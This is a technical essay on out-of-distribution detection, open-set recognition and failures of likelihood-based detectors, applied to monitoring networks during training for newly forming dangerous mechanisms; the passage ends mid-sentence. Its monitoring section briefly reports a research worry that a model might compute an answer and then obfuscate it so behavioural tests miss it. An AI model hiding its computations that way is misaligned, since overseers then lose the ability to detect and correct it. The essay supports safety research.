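# Lessons from out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition for monitoring training

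## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and monitoring a network during training

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike those a neural network was trained on. Open-set recognition is a related task for classifiers, the networks that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. An open-set classifier has to sort inputs from the classes it knows and reject inputs from any class that was absent from its training. Researchers have studied both tasks mostly with images. Both are difficult because the detector has to pick out something new that nobody can describe or supply an example of in advance.

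Monitoring a neural network during training for dangerous abilities that nobody has yet described is much like detecting unfamiliar images. Research on unfamiliar images is older and includes careful studies of how detectors fail. If the two problems are alike, training monitors could fail in similar ways.

Unfamiliar images are a problem because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on. A network trained to tell cats from dogs will label any picture "cat" or "dog", often with high probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its top digit a probability of 91% on average.

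### A sketch of a cat, then an aeroplane

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier was trained only on photographs, and we then give it a pencil sketch of a cat and a photograph of an aeroplane.

In open-set recognition, the classifier should label the sketch "cat" because cat is one of the training classes, even though the sketch looks like nothing in the training set. It should reject the aeroplane, which belongs to none of those classes.

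OOD detection is harder to define. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines it as detecting test samples from a distribution other than the training distribution. Taken literally, this covers both the aeroplane and the sketch. But most researchers take "distribution" to mean the distribution of labels, so they want the aeroplane flagged and the sketch let through, as in open-set recognition. A minority would flag both.

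Anomaly detection, a third and broader field, defines what is normal and treats all of it as a single class. An anomaly detector for cats and dogs never has to tell a cat from a dog. Yang and colleagues divide the field into sensory and semantic anomaly detection. Sensory anomaly detection looks for surface differences in the same kind of object, such as a scratch on a factory part, and would flag the sketch. Semantic anomaly detection looks for a different kind of object and would flag the aeroplane. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) adds that anomaly detectors often have to learn from data that already contain a few unlabelled anomalies, whereas the other fields assume a clean reference set.

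OOD detection and open-set recognition differ mainly in how researchers test them. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, such as by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and testing on the other four. OOD researchers treat one whole dataset as familiar and others as unfamiliar. A common pair is CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) as the familiar set and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar images then differ in both class and style, so a detector can score well by reacting to either difference. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran methods from each field on the other's tests and found that methods good at one tended to be good at the other. They also criticised the standard large benchmarks for mixing new classes with new styles.

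Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, found that work with CLIP, a model trained on a vast collection of images and captions, had largely absorbed open-set recognition into OOD detection. CLIP's training gave it such broad knowledge that being unlike the training data no longer identifies the inputs users care about. Researchers instead call an image unfamiliar when it matches none of the class names the user has typed in. An image of an aeroplane is out of distribution if "aeroplane" is missing from that list, even if CLIP saw aeroplanes during training. Unfamiliarity to a broadly trained model therefore depends on a reference that somebody chose.

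### Semantic shift and covariate shift

The sketch is an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same. If X is the input and Y is its label, P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the rule that connects inputs to labels, does not. The aeroplane is an example of semantic shift, a change in what the data are about, such as the arrival of a new class.

The formulas for semantic shift are less settled. Yang and colleagues write it as a change in P(Y), which taken literally would include a rise in the share of dogs. Researchers in the field use the term only for labels that the training set lacks, and *ClusterMine* (2025) states this more exactly by requiring that the new and old label sets do not overlap. Wang and colleagues use a different formula, in which P(Y | X) changes and P(X) stays fixed. That is hard to reconcile with the aeroplane example,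 because the training photographs contained no aeroplanes and so the inputs have changed too.

Yang and colleagues note that a shift in P(Y) also shifts P(X), and this matters more than the choice of formula. A detector receives only inputs, which change whether P(Y) shifts or only P(X) does, so a picture's distance from the training pictures cannot by itself show which kind of shift has happened. That distance also depends on the space in which one measures it. Salehi and colleagues point out that a sample can be close to the others in raw pixels but far from them in a network's learned representation. A representation that ignored drawing style and kept the animal's outline would put the sketch among the cats, while one that recorded texture would not.

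Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the sketch at all. *ClusterMine* states the majority view, that an ideal detector reacts to semantic shift and ignores covariate shift. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that some changes in appearance spoil the task even though the classes stay the same. For example, a scan with a large artefact across it may be impossible to diagnose. On this view, covariate shift ranges from harmless blemishes to damage that makes the task meaningless, with no agreed line between them.

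Covariate shift can also cause ordinary classification errors. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a network trained on photographs of dogs will probably misclassify drawings of dogs, even though the correct label is still "dog". Under the majority view, the classifier should label these drawings correctly and the detector should not flag them.

### Four scores

A detector of this kind uses a score to turn each input into one number, and raises an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores, but much of the evidence on how these detectors behave comes from four of them.

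Two of the four need only the output of a classifier. Its last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. Write fₖ(x) for the logit of class k on input x. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, is the largest of them:

MSP(x) = maxₖ [ exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)) ]

A low value counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score instead:

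E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x) / T)

T is a constant called the temperature, which can simply be 1. A high energy counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. At T = 1, the log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) equals the energy plus the largest logit: log MSP(x) = E(x) + maxₖ fₖ(x). Suppose a cat photograph produces logits of 10 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", and the aeroplane produces 3 and −3. The gap is six in both cases, so both have a maximum softmax probability of 0.998, but their energies are about −10 and −3. Liu and colleagues show a real example with a CIFAR-10 image and a house number, which have softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

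The Mahalanobis distance looks one step further inside the network. Let h(x) be the vector of activations just before the last layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean μₖ of these vectors for each training class, along with a single covariance matrix S that describes how the vectors spread around their class means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

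D(x) = minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

The inverse covariance S⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the training data vary along it. A deviation of 10 units adds only 1 to the score in a direction where the standard deviation is 10, but a deviation of one unit adds 100 where the standard deviation is 0.1. If there are no class labels, a single mean for all the reference data can replace the class means. The score is based on the assumption that each class has a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. If that holds, ranking inputs by distance is equivalent to ranking them by their density under the nearest class.

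Log-likelihood drops the classifier altogether. A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, and assigns to each input x a density p(x; θ), where θ stands for the model's weights. The score is

log p(x; θ)

and a low value counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace the proposal back to a 1994 paper by Bishop. The reasoning is natural enough: where the density is low, the classifier probably saw too few examples to be reliable. But a density is not a probability. A variable spread evenly over an interval of length 0.2 has a density of 5 everywhere in it, and 5 is no probability of anything. To get a probability one has to integrate the density over a region, and a single image is a point.

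### Thresholds and errors

A detector's scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs nearly always overlap, so any threshold produces some errors. The false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags. Moving the threshold to lower this rate makes the detector miss more unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare anomaly scores without choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more anomalous than a random familiar one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Suppose three familiar inputs have anomaly scores of 1, 2 and 3, and two unfamiliar inputs have scores of 2.5 and 4. The unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A threshold of 2.4 catches both unfamiliar inputs but also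 flags one of the three familiar ones, a false positive rate of one in three. Raising the threshold to 3.5 removes that false positive but misses one of the two unfamiliar inputs.

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. In Hendrycks and Gimpel, a digit classifier's confidence was 91% on pure noise but usually higher on real digits, so the same probabilities separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90.

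A good AUROC can also hide a great deal. In the tests that Liu and colleagues ran on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with six unfamiliar datasets, the average AUROC barely moved between the softmax score (0.909) and the energy score (0.919). At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, though, the softmax score missed 51% of the unfamiliar ones and the energy score 33%. (Liu and colleagues call those misses "false positives", because they count familiar inputs as the positive class. Lee and colleagues use the same convention. It reverses the ordinary meaning of the term but leaves the AUROC as it was.)

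Hendrycks and Gimpel also warn that AUROC is a poor guide when one group greatly outnumbers the other. A detector with a 5% false positive rate raises 500 false alarms on ten thousand harmless cases. If only ten other cases matter and the detector catches them all, people still have to check 510 alarms to find those ten.

### Watching a network as it learns

Training a neural network adjusts its weights in many small steps. Along the way, engineers save copies called checkpoints, each a complete network that researchers can run and analyse. Developmental interpretability uses checkpoints to study how structure forms, meaning any feature, circuit or other internal organisation the network has learned.

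One well-studied structure is the induction head, a component of language models that continues repeated sequences. After A B C A B, for example, it raises the probability of C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes how induction heads formed in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. They appeared in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text, and the models' use of earlier context improved sharply at the same time. The overall training loss, which engineers usually watch, showed only a small bump.

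*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a research programme to detect when a network's structure changes during training, localise the change to a subset of the weights, and relate it to everything else the network computes. Ideally, developers could then prevent a dangerous capability from forming, or abort the run. The proposal draws on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical account of learning, which predicts that learning proceeds through phase transitions, sudden moves from one kind of internal configuration to another. About two years later, a follow-up from the same programme, *Developmental interpretability ≠ interpretability-over-time*, reserved the name for work based on that theory, but acknowledged that many people now use it for any study of how structure forms over training. The broader sense is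 the useful one for a training monitor, a procedure that compares checkpoints and raises an alarm when something new appears, because this task doesn't depend on a particular theory.

Researchers already look for specific dangers they fear. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, directions in a network's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice. Movement along these directions during fine-tuning tracks changes in the model's personality, but researchers have to specify the trait first. Progress measures, numbers that rise gradually as a mechanism forms, have a similar limitation. Researchers typically take apart the finished mechanism at the end of training, work out what to measure, and then measure it in earlier checkpoints. This works for a network that has learned modular addition, but it can't be used to catch a harmful mechanism that is forming for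 the first time and that nobody has yet taken apart. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for early warning from a network's internals is retrospective in this way.

Testing behaviour can also miss problems. Hoogland and colleagues raise the possibility that a model might compute an answer and then obfuscate it because that serves its training objective better, so its outputs would look fine. In a comment on their post, John Wentworth gave another reason to care about sudden changes. While a network changes slowly, people can see where it is heading and have time to react, but extrapolation fails at a phase transition. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a more ambitious hope, to move from auditing finished models to governing training while it happens.

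An alarm with no specific target can show that something has appeared, but people still have to find out what it is. Hoogland and colleagues need little more than this for the modest end of their programme, which aims to identify when and where to apply existing evaluation and interpretability tools. This triage is useful only if there are few enough alarms to investigate. Their list of ways the agenda could fail includes the possibility that transitions happen almost constantly, with no effective way to sort them. It also includes the opposite possibility, that most important structure forms gradually and has no distinct transition to detect.

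Those two worries look a lot like false positives and misses. The resemblance to image detection can be laid out term by term:

| Role | Unfamiliar inputs | Training monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as familiar | Reference data | Earlier checkpoints |
| What the detector judges | A new input | A change in the network |
| What it should let pass | Covariate shift (the sketch of a cat) | Harmless drift |
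| What it should flag | Semantic shift (the aeroplane) | A new mechanism |

In harmless drift, the weights and activations keep changing while the network does the same things in the same way, perhaps a little more accurately. A new mechanism is a computation that earlier checkpoints did not perform, such as the induction head. A monitor detects change in both cases, just as an image detector registers both the sketch and the aeroplane as changed inputs.

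The correspondence in the table is a hypothesis, and it may fail, for example because successive checkpoints are not independent samples in the way that photographs are. If it holds, some training monitors should have the same flaw as detectors that react more to pencil strokes than to aeroplanes. They would flag large weight changes that add no new mechanism and miss the formation of a small new circuit. To test this, researchers need a training run in which they know independently which changes are new mechanisms and which are drift. They can then score both kinds of change without using that knowledge and compute the AUROC between them.

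## Experiments in which generative models prefer unfamiliar images

Log-likelihood works as a detector only if a generative model assigns a lower density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this in 2018 and found that models often assigned a higher density to unfamiliar images than to their training data.

Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is a chain of invertible steps that turns an image x into a vector z of the same size, and training adjusts the steps so that the vectors resemble draws from a simple Gaussian distribution. Because every step is invertible, the density of an image has an exact formula:

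log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The last term, called the volume term, measures how much the flow stretches space around x. Researchers usually convert the result into bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

D is the number of pixel values in the image, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. A lower figure means the image is more likely under the model. The figure is roughly the number of bits per pixel value that a compression scheme based on the model would use, compared with 8 bits for an uncompressed value.

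Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on the house numbers of SVHN, where fewer bits mean higher density. Over 3,072 pixel values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house number a density roughly 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A Glow trained on house numbers scored 2.06 on them, not much better than the 2.39 from the model trained on CIFAR-10. The same thing happened with FashionMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. Glow trained on it scored 2.96 on its own test images and 1.83 on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

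The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd images could not explain these averages. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, later measured an AUROC of about 0.06 for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, far worse than guessing.

### Controls

Nalisnick and colleagues then tried to eliminate the effect, first by using other kinds of generative model. They tested a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Both assigned a higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and to digits than to clothing.

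The researchers next tested whether the volume term explained why house numbers got higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. Glow's log-likelihood is the sum of log p(z) and this volume term. House numbers scored slightly lower on log p(z), as they should, but their higher volume term more than made up for it. The researchers then trained a constant-volume version of Glow, in which the volume term is the same for every image, and house numbers still got higher likelihoods.

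Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models with different starting weights left the gap almost unchanged. House numbers had the better score throughout training, so late overfitting did not cause the failure, and stopping that run early would not have produced a working detector.

Tests on artificial images suggested a possible cause. The CIFAR-10 model gave a plain grey square a far higher likelihood than any real photograph, at 0.59 bits per dimension, while random noise scored 15.8. Moving the pixel values of real images towards mid-grey also raised their likelihood. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. These two properties are enough to predict that constant-volume flows will assign house numbers the higher likelihood.

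Swapping the training and test datasets removed the effect. Glow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, and Glow trained on digits gave images of clothing a lower likelihood than digits. Kirichenko and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.99 or more for these pairings. A researcher who tested only these pairings would have concluded that likelihood is an excellent detector. Treating high likelihood as a sign of unfamiliarity would not work either, because random noise would then be rated extremely familiar.

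### What the flows had learned

Kirichenko and colleagues examined what information the flows use to assign likelihoods. These flows consist largely of coupling layers, each of which hides part of its input and uses a small network to shift and scale the hidden part based on the visible part. Scaling up the hidden values increases the volume term, but it also pushes z away from the centre of the Gaussian unless the shift has first brought those values close to zero. The likelihood is therefore high when the network predicts the hidden pixels well.

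The hidden and visible pixels usually alternate like the squares of a checkerboard. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in almost any image, so the network can predict a hidden pixel from the visible ones around it, whatever the picture shows. A flow trained only on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits about as well as those of clothing, and black backgrounds were especially easy to predict.

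Hiding the whole top or bottom half of the image removes most of this help from neighbours. The first layer then predicted its hidden half poorly, but later layers reconstructed theirs almost perfectly, even for digits, where the bottom half alone is not enough to work out the top. They could do this because the first layer had encoded information about the top half into the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it. This method also works on any kind of image.

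Maximum-likelihood training does little to prevent a model from assigning high density to unfamiliar images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of images outside the training set, there is another density that is identical on the training images and as high as one likes on the outside ones. They keep the original density in tiny balls around the training images, which together hold less than half of the total probability. They then move the remaining probability into neighbourhoods of the outside images that are small enough to reach the desired density. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so the choice between them depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

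The flows had still learned something about image content. Kirichenko and colleagues took a flow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and fed it images from other datasets. When they replaced the part of z that corresponds to the centre of the image with random values and ran the flow backwards, a face appeared in the middle. The model could produce faces, but the absence of a face barely lowered an image's likelihood.

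If local prediction causes this preference, making such prediction harder should weaken it. Kirichenko and colleagues put a bottleneck into the small networks so that they could no longer copy their input to their output. With a narrow bottleneck, a flow trained on clothing gave digits a much lower likelihood than clothing. A flow trained on CelebA improved too, but still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

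Training the flows on image features instead of pixels worked better. The researchers took the features from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The AUROC was above 0.99 for five of the six pairings of CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The exception was the original hard case, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where it rose from 0.06 to 0.73. This method relies on outside knowledge, because the classifier had already learned to recognise objects.

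Kirichenko and colleagues also trained the flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA. It separated those two sets cleanly, so the architecture could tell them apart, but it still gave house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. When they trained it against house numbers instead, it failed to detect CelebA. They note that an earlier PixelCNN experiment by Hendrycks and others had more success with a much broader set of outliers, so part of the problem may be that the examples were too narrow.

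### Subtracting the background

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) kept the trained model and corrected its score. They assumed that every input has a background part and a semantic part, and that the background dominates the likelihood. In their FashionMNIST experiment, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with the image's log-likelihood.

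Their remedy was to train a second model on damaged copies of the training data, typically with 10 to 20% of the pixel values replaced at random. The damage destroys the shape of a shirt but leaves the general statistics of the background. The new score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

LLR(x) = log p(x; θ) − log p(x; θ₀)

Here θ₀ stands for the background model's weights. If both models describe the background equally well, the background's contribution cancels. The mean AUROC over ten runs rose from 0.09 to 0.99 for digits against clothing, and from 0.10 to 0.93 for house numbers against CIFAR-10.

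These gains are large, but Ren and colleagues chose the amount of damage using other unfamiliar datasets, such as a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 for the house-number test. They report that simulated outliers can serve the same purpose.

Their test on bacterial DNA came closer to changing only the content. The familiar data were short sequences from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011, and the unfamiliar data came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.63, partly because it depended heavily on the proportion of G and C in a sequence. The ratio raised this to 0.76, the best of the methods they compared but well short of the image results. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.53, compared with 0.94 for telling digits from clothing.

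Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, replaced the background model with an ordinary image compressor. They had noticed that simple images received high likelihoods regardless of their content. To check this, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, and its likelihood rose steadily as it became simpler. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's compressed size and its log-likelihood was −0.9 or stronger.

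Their score subtracts L(x), the compressed size in bits per dimension, from the model's own figure:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

A high value means the general-purpose compressor does well on the image compared with the trained model, which suggests that the image is unfamiliar. The table gives AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The middle column gives results for PNG file size alone, without the model, where a larger file is taken as the sign of unfamiliarity. The corrected score uses FLIF, a stronger compressor than PNG.

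| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | PNG size alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of 100 classes) | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

On house numbers, a model with millions of weights did no better than the size of a PNG file. The correction fixed that case, but it helped much less with CIFAR-100, whose images look like those of CIFAR-10 and mostly show other things. Even 0.74 is flattering. Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar images with the training images, and by that measure CIFAR-10's own test images scored 0.62. With a PixelCNN++ model in place of Glow, the corrected score for CIFAR-100 was only 0.54. (The two sets share some kinds of animals and vehicles, so a perfect score would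 not be reasonable.)

The choice of compressor matters as well. For digits against clothing, Glow's AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF and 0.49 with JPEG2000.

### Changing the test or the model

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed treating suspiciously high likelihoods as a warning too. Samples from a distribution nearly all fall in its typical set, which need not be where the density is highest. The CIFAR-10 model, for instance, never generates anything like a house number, despite the high density it gives them. Their test takes a batch of M inputs and raises an alarm if

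| −(1/M) Σₘ log p(xₘ; θ) − H | > ε

H is the average of −log p(x; θ) over the training data. To set ε, they repeatedly drew batches of held-out familiar images and chose a threshold so that about 99% of those batches fell below it.

For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test caught 42% of batches of two house numbers and every batch of ten, while flagging 1% of familiar batches. It did badly where the likelihoods of the two datasets overlapped. Even with batches of 150 images, it flagged only about 20% of those from CIFAR-100. For Glow trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR images peaked at nearly the same value, so no likelihood threshold could reliably separate them. A PixelCNN trained on clothing had the same problem with NotMNIST, a set of printed letters, although the test detected the letters easily when it used a VAE trained on the same clothing.

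Each batch also has to contain only one kind of image, and Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs rarely arrive sorted this way. Serrà and colleagues tried a similar two-sided test on single images. With Glow, it raised the AUROC from 0.08 to 0.85 for house numbers but lowered it from 0.62 to 0.46 for CelebA.

Choi, Jang and Alemi made another proposal in 2018, which was to use an ensemble of generative models and penalise images on which their likelihoods disagreed. They reported nearly perfect results on CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues, in their paper on typicality, could not reproduce these results with five Glow models, and house numbers still scored at least as high as CIFAR-10 images. Ren and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.22 when they used the same method to distinguish digits from clothing.

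Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, changed the model's prior, the distribution that z should follow. A flow or VAE normally fits trousers, shoes and bags into a single Gaussian, which may leave regions of high density between them. Kamoi and Kobayashi instead used several Gaussians placed far apart and assigned each class or cluster of training images to one of them. With two classes of clothing, trousers and sneakers, the models gave digits a much lower likelihood than with a single Gaussian.

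Kamoi and Kobayashi found a single CIFAR-10 class too varied for the method, so they trained on one cluster of similar images from each of two classes. Even then, the effect on Glow was limited. They conclude that the method is difficult to apply to complex data, even with prior knowledge of the classes.

### How the repairs held up

*Resultant* (2024) shows that subtracting a background model's score, as the likelihood ratio does, widens the gap between the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar data only if the background model also scores the unfamiliar data higher. This condition holds for images of house numbers, but if the unfamiliar images are more complex than the familiar ones, the subtraction may well narrow the gap. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (November 2026) still describes the ratio as an incomplete solution, because the user has to find the relevant background statistics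 and train a model of them.

The compression correction has failed on other pairs. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, confirmed that it works well on house numbers when the familiar images are CIFAR-10 or CelebA. But when TinyImageNet was familiar and CIFAR-10 unfamiliar, it raised the AUROC of an autoregressive model (the same family as PixelCNN) only from 0.28 to 0.39. With one of their VAEs, it lowered the AUROC for CelebA against CIFAR-10 from 0.64, which is above chance, to 0.39, which is below it.

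Newer generative models still have the underlying problem. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. It proposed another complexity-corrected ratio, with results comparable to the best generative detectors of the time. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) combine several measures of similarity, recorded at different stages of the denoising process, instead of relying on a single corrected number. This method matched or beat leading detectors on their image and tabular benchmarks and could also distinguish between different kinds of unfamiliar data. It is more promising than another correction to the likelihood, though success on benchmarks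 has misled people in this field before.

Wang, Dai and colleagues fitted a single multivariate Gaussian, which involves no deep network, to the pixels. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02 for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, so the failure is not limited to deep networks. They then used the same Gaussian to predict each pixel value from earlier ones and checked whether the prediction errors were still correlated, which they should not be in familiar images.

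This test achieved an AUROC of 0.95 for house numbers against CIFAR-10 and 0.92 for CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet. Its lowest AUROC across six pairs was 0.67, for CelebA against CIFAR-10, so it generalised better than the compression correction. But it relies on linear correlations between pixels and does not represent objects such as faces or trucks. A detector can therefore do well on most of these standard pairs without recognising any objects in the images.

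## What theory says a density or distance score can establish

Even a single Gaussian fitted to raw pixels gives house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs, so the cause can't be specific to deep networks. Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result in their 2018 paper using little more than the means and variances of the pixels.

### Why lower variance raises the density

Let p* be the distribution of the training images (CIFAR-10) and q the distribution of the unfamiliar ones (SVHN). The model prefers the unfamiliar images on average if this gap is positive:

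G = E_q[log p(x; θ)] − E_p*[log p(x; θ)]

E_q and E_p* are averages over the two distributions. To estimate the gap, approximate the log-density around some point x₀ by a quadratic:

log p(x; θ) ≈ log p(x₀; θ) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ C (x − x₀)

Here g is the slope at x₀ and C is the curvature, a matrix of second derivatives. Averaging over each distribution and subtracting removes the constant:

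G ≈ gᵀ(m_q − m_p*) + ½ Tr[C (S_q − S_p*)]

The m's are the two means, the S's measure how the two datasets spread around x₀, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If both datasets have mean x₀, the first term vanishes, the S's are the covariance matrices, and only curvature times the difference in spread remains. Near a peak the log-density curves downwards, so the dataset with less spread gets the higher average.

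A constant-volume flow makes this more specific, because its volume term has no curvature. That leaves the Gaussian term, −‖z‖²/(2σ²), where σ² is the Gaussian's variance. Nalisnick and colleagues treat the flow as multiplying every pixel value in colour channel c by a constant α_c, which depends on the weights that mix the colours. The curvature for that channel is then −α_c²/σ². If pixel values are also uncorrelated with one another, the gap becomes

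G ≈ −(1/2σ²) Σ_c α_c² (V_q,c − V_p*,c)

V is the variance summed over the 1,024 pixel positions in a channel. For the three channels it is 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 in CIFAR-10. Putting these in gives

G ≈ −(1/2σ²) [α₁²(49.6 − 61.9) + α₂²(52.7 − 59.2) + α₃²(53.6 − 68.1)]
= (1/2σ²) [12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²]

A square is never negative, so G cannot be negative, whatever weights the flow has learned. The gap's size depends on σ and the α's. It is 16.65 nats, or about 24 bits, when σ and every α equal 1, and larger α's make it larger.

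Swapping the two datasets reverses every difference, which is why a model trained on SVHN (house numbers) gives CIFAR-10 the lower likelihood. The formula also predicts the results for models trained on ImageNet, which has the highest variance of the datasets compared. Glow trained on ImageNet gave a higher likelihood to SVHN and both CIFAR sets than to ImageNet itself.

Some of the derivation's assumptions are better than others. The two datasets have roughly equal means, since the average value of any one pixel differs between them by less than 38 on a scale of 0 to 255. The Gaussian can be replaced by any log-concave density (one whose logarithm never curves upwards) without changing the sign. But the quadratic approximation is accurate only near x₀, and neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated. Treating the α's as constant is also a simplification, because a real coupling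 layer shifts each hidden pixel by an amount that depends on the visible ones, which can add curvature of either sign. The derivation therefore establishes the result for any parameters only for the simplified flow. For real flows, it is a good explanation of a pattern that the experiments found independently.

### A perfect model can fail too

It would be natural to blame the model and wait for a better one. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, show why this may not help. For any dataset with distribution Q, the average log-likelihood under a model P_θ splits into two parts:

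E_Q[log p(x; θ)] = −KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the model describes Q, and is zero for a perfect match. H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures roughly how varied its samples are. Detection requires the KL divergence alone, but the detector's score is the sum of the divergence and H(Q).

Suppose the familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model matches that distribution exactly. The divergence is zero and the entropy is 1.419 nats, so the average log-likelihood is −1.419. Unfamiliar data with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 have a divergence of 0.318 but an entropy of only 0.726, so their average log-likelihood is higher, at −1.044.

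In one dimension, the two sets of scores overlap a great deal. With 3,072 independent values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, the gap between their means grows to 1,152 nats, while the random variation grows much more slowly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often an unfamiliar sample scores higher than a familiar one. In this example, it would do so in at least 99.8% of random pairs under a perfect model.

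The same equation explains why subtracting a background model helps. If R is the background model, with density r(x), both averages contain H(Q) and it cancels:

E_Q[log p(x; θ) − log r(x)] = KL(Q ‖ R) − KL(Q ‖ P_θ)

The result depends on how far the unfamiliar data lie from each of the two models, so a poorly chosen R can still ruin it.

### The typical set

An input can have a very high density under a model that would almost never produce it. This happens with high-dimensional Gaussians. If a Gaussian has 3,072 independent values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its density is highest at the origin, where every value is 0. But the squared distance of a sample from the origin is a sum of 3,072 squares, each averaging 1, so it is nearly always close to 3,072. Nearly all samples therefore lie in a thin shell with a radius of about √3,072, or 55. The chance that a sample falls within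 50 of the origin is less than one in a trillion.

This happens because probability is density times volume. The density falls with distance r from the origin as exp(−r²/2), while the area of the shell at that distance grows as r³⁰⁷¹. Their product peaks near r = 55. The log-density at the origin is about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample, but the region around the origin has almost no volume.

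The shell is this Gaussian's typical set. With a threshold of ε, a single sample x from a d-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1 passes the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues if

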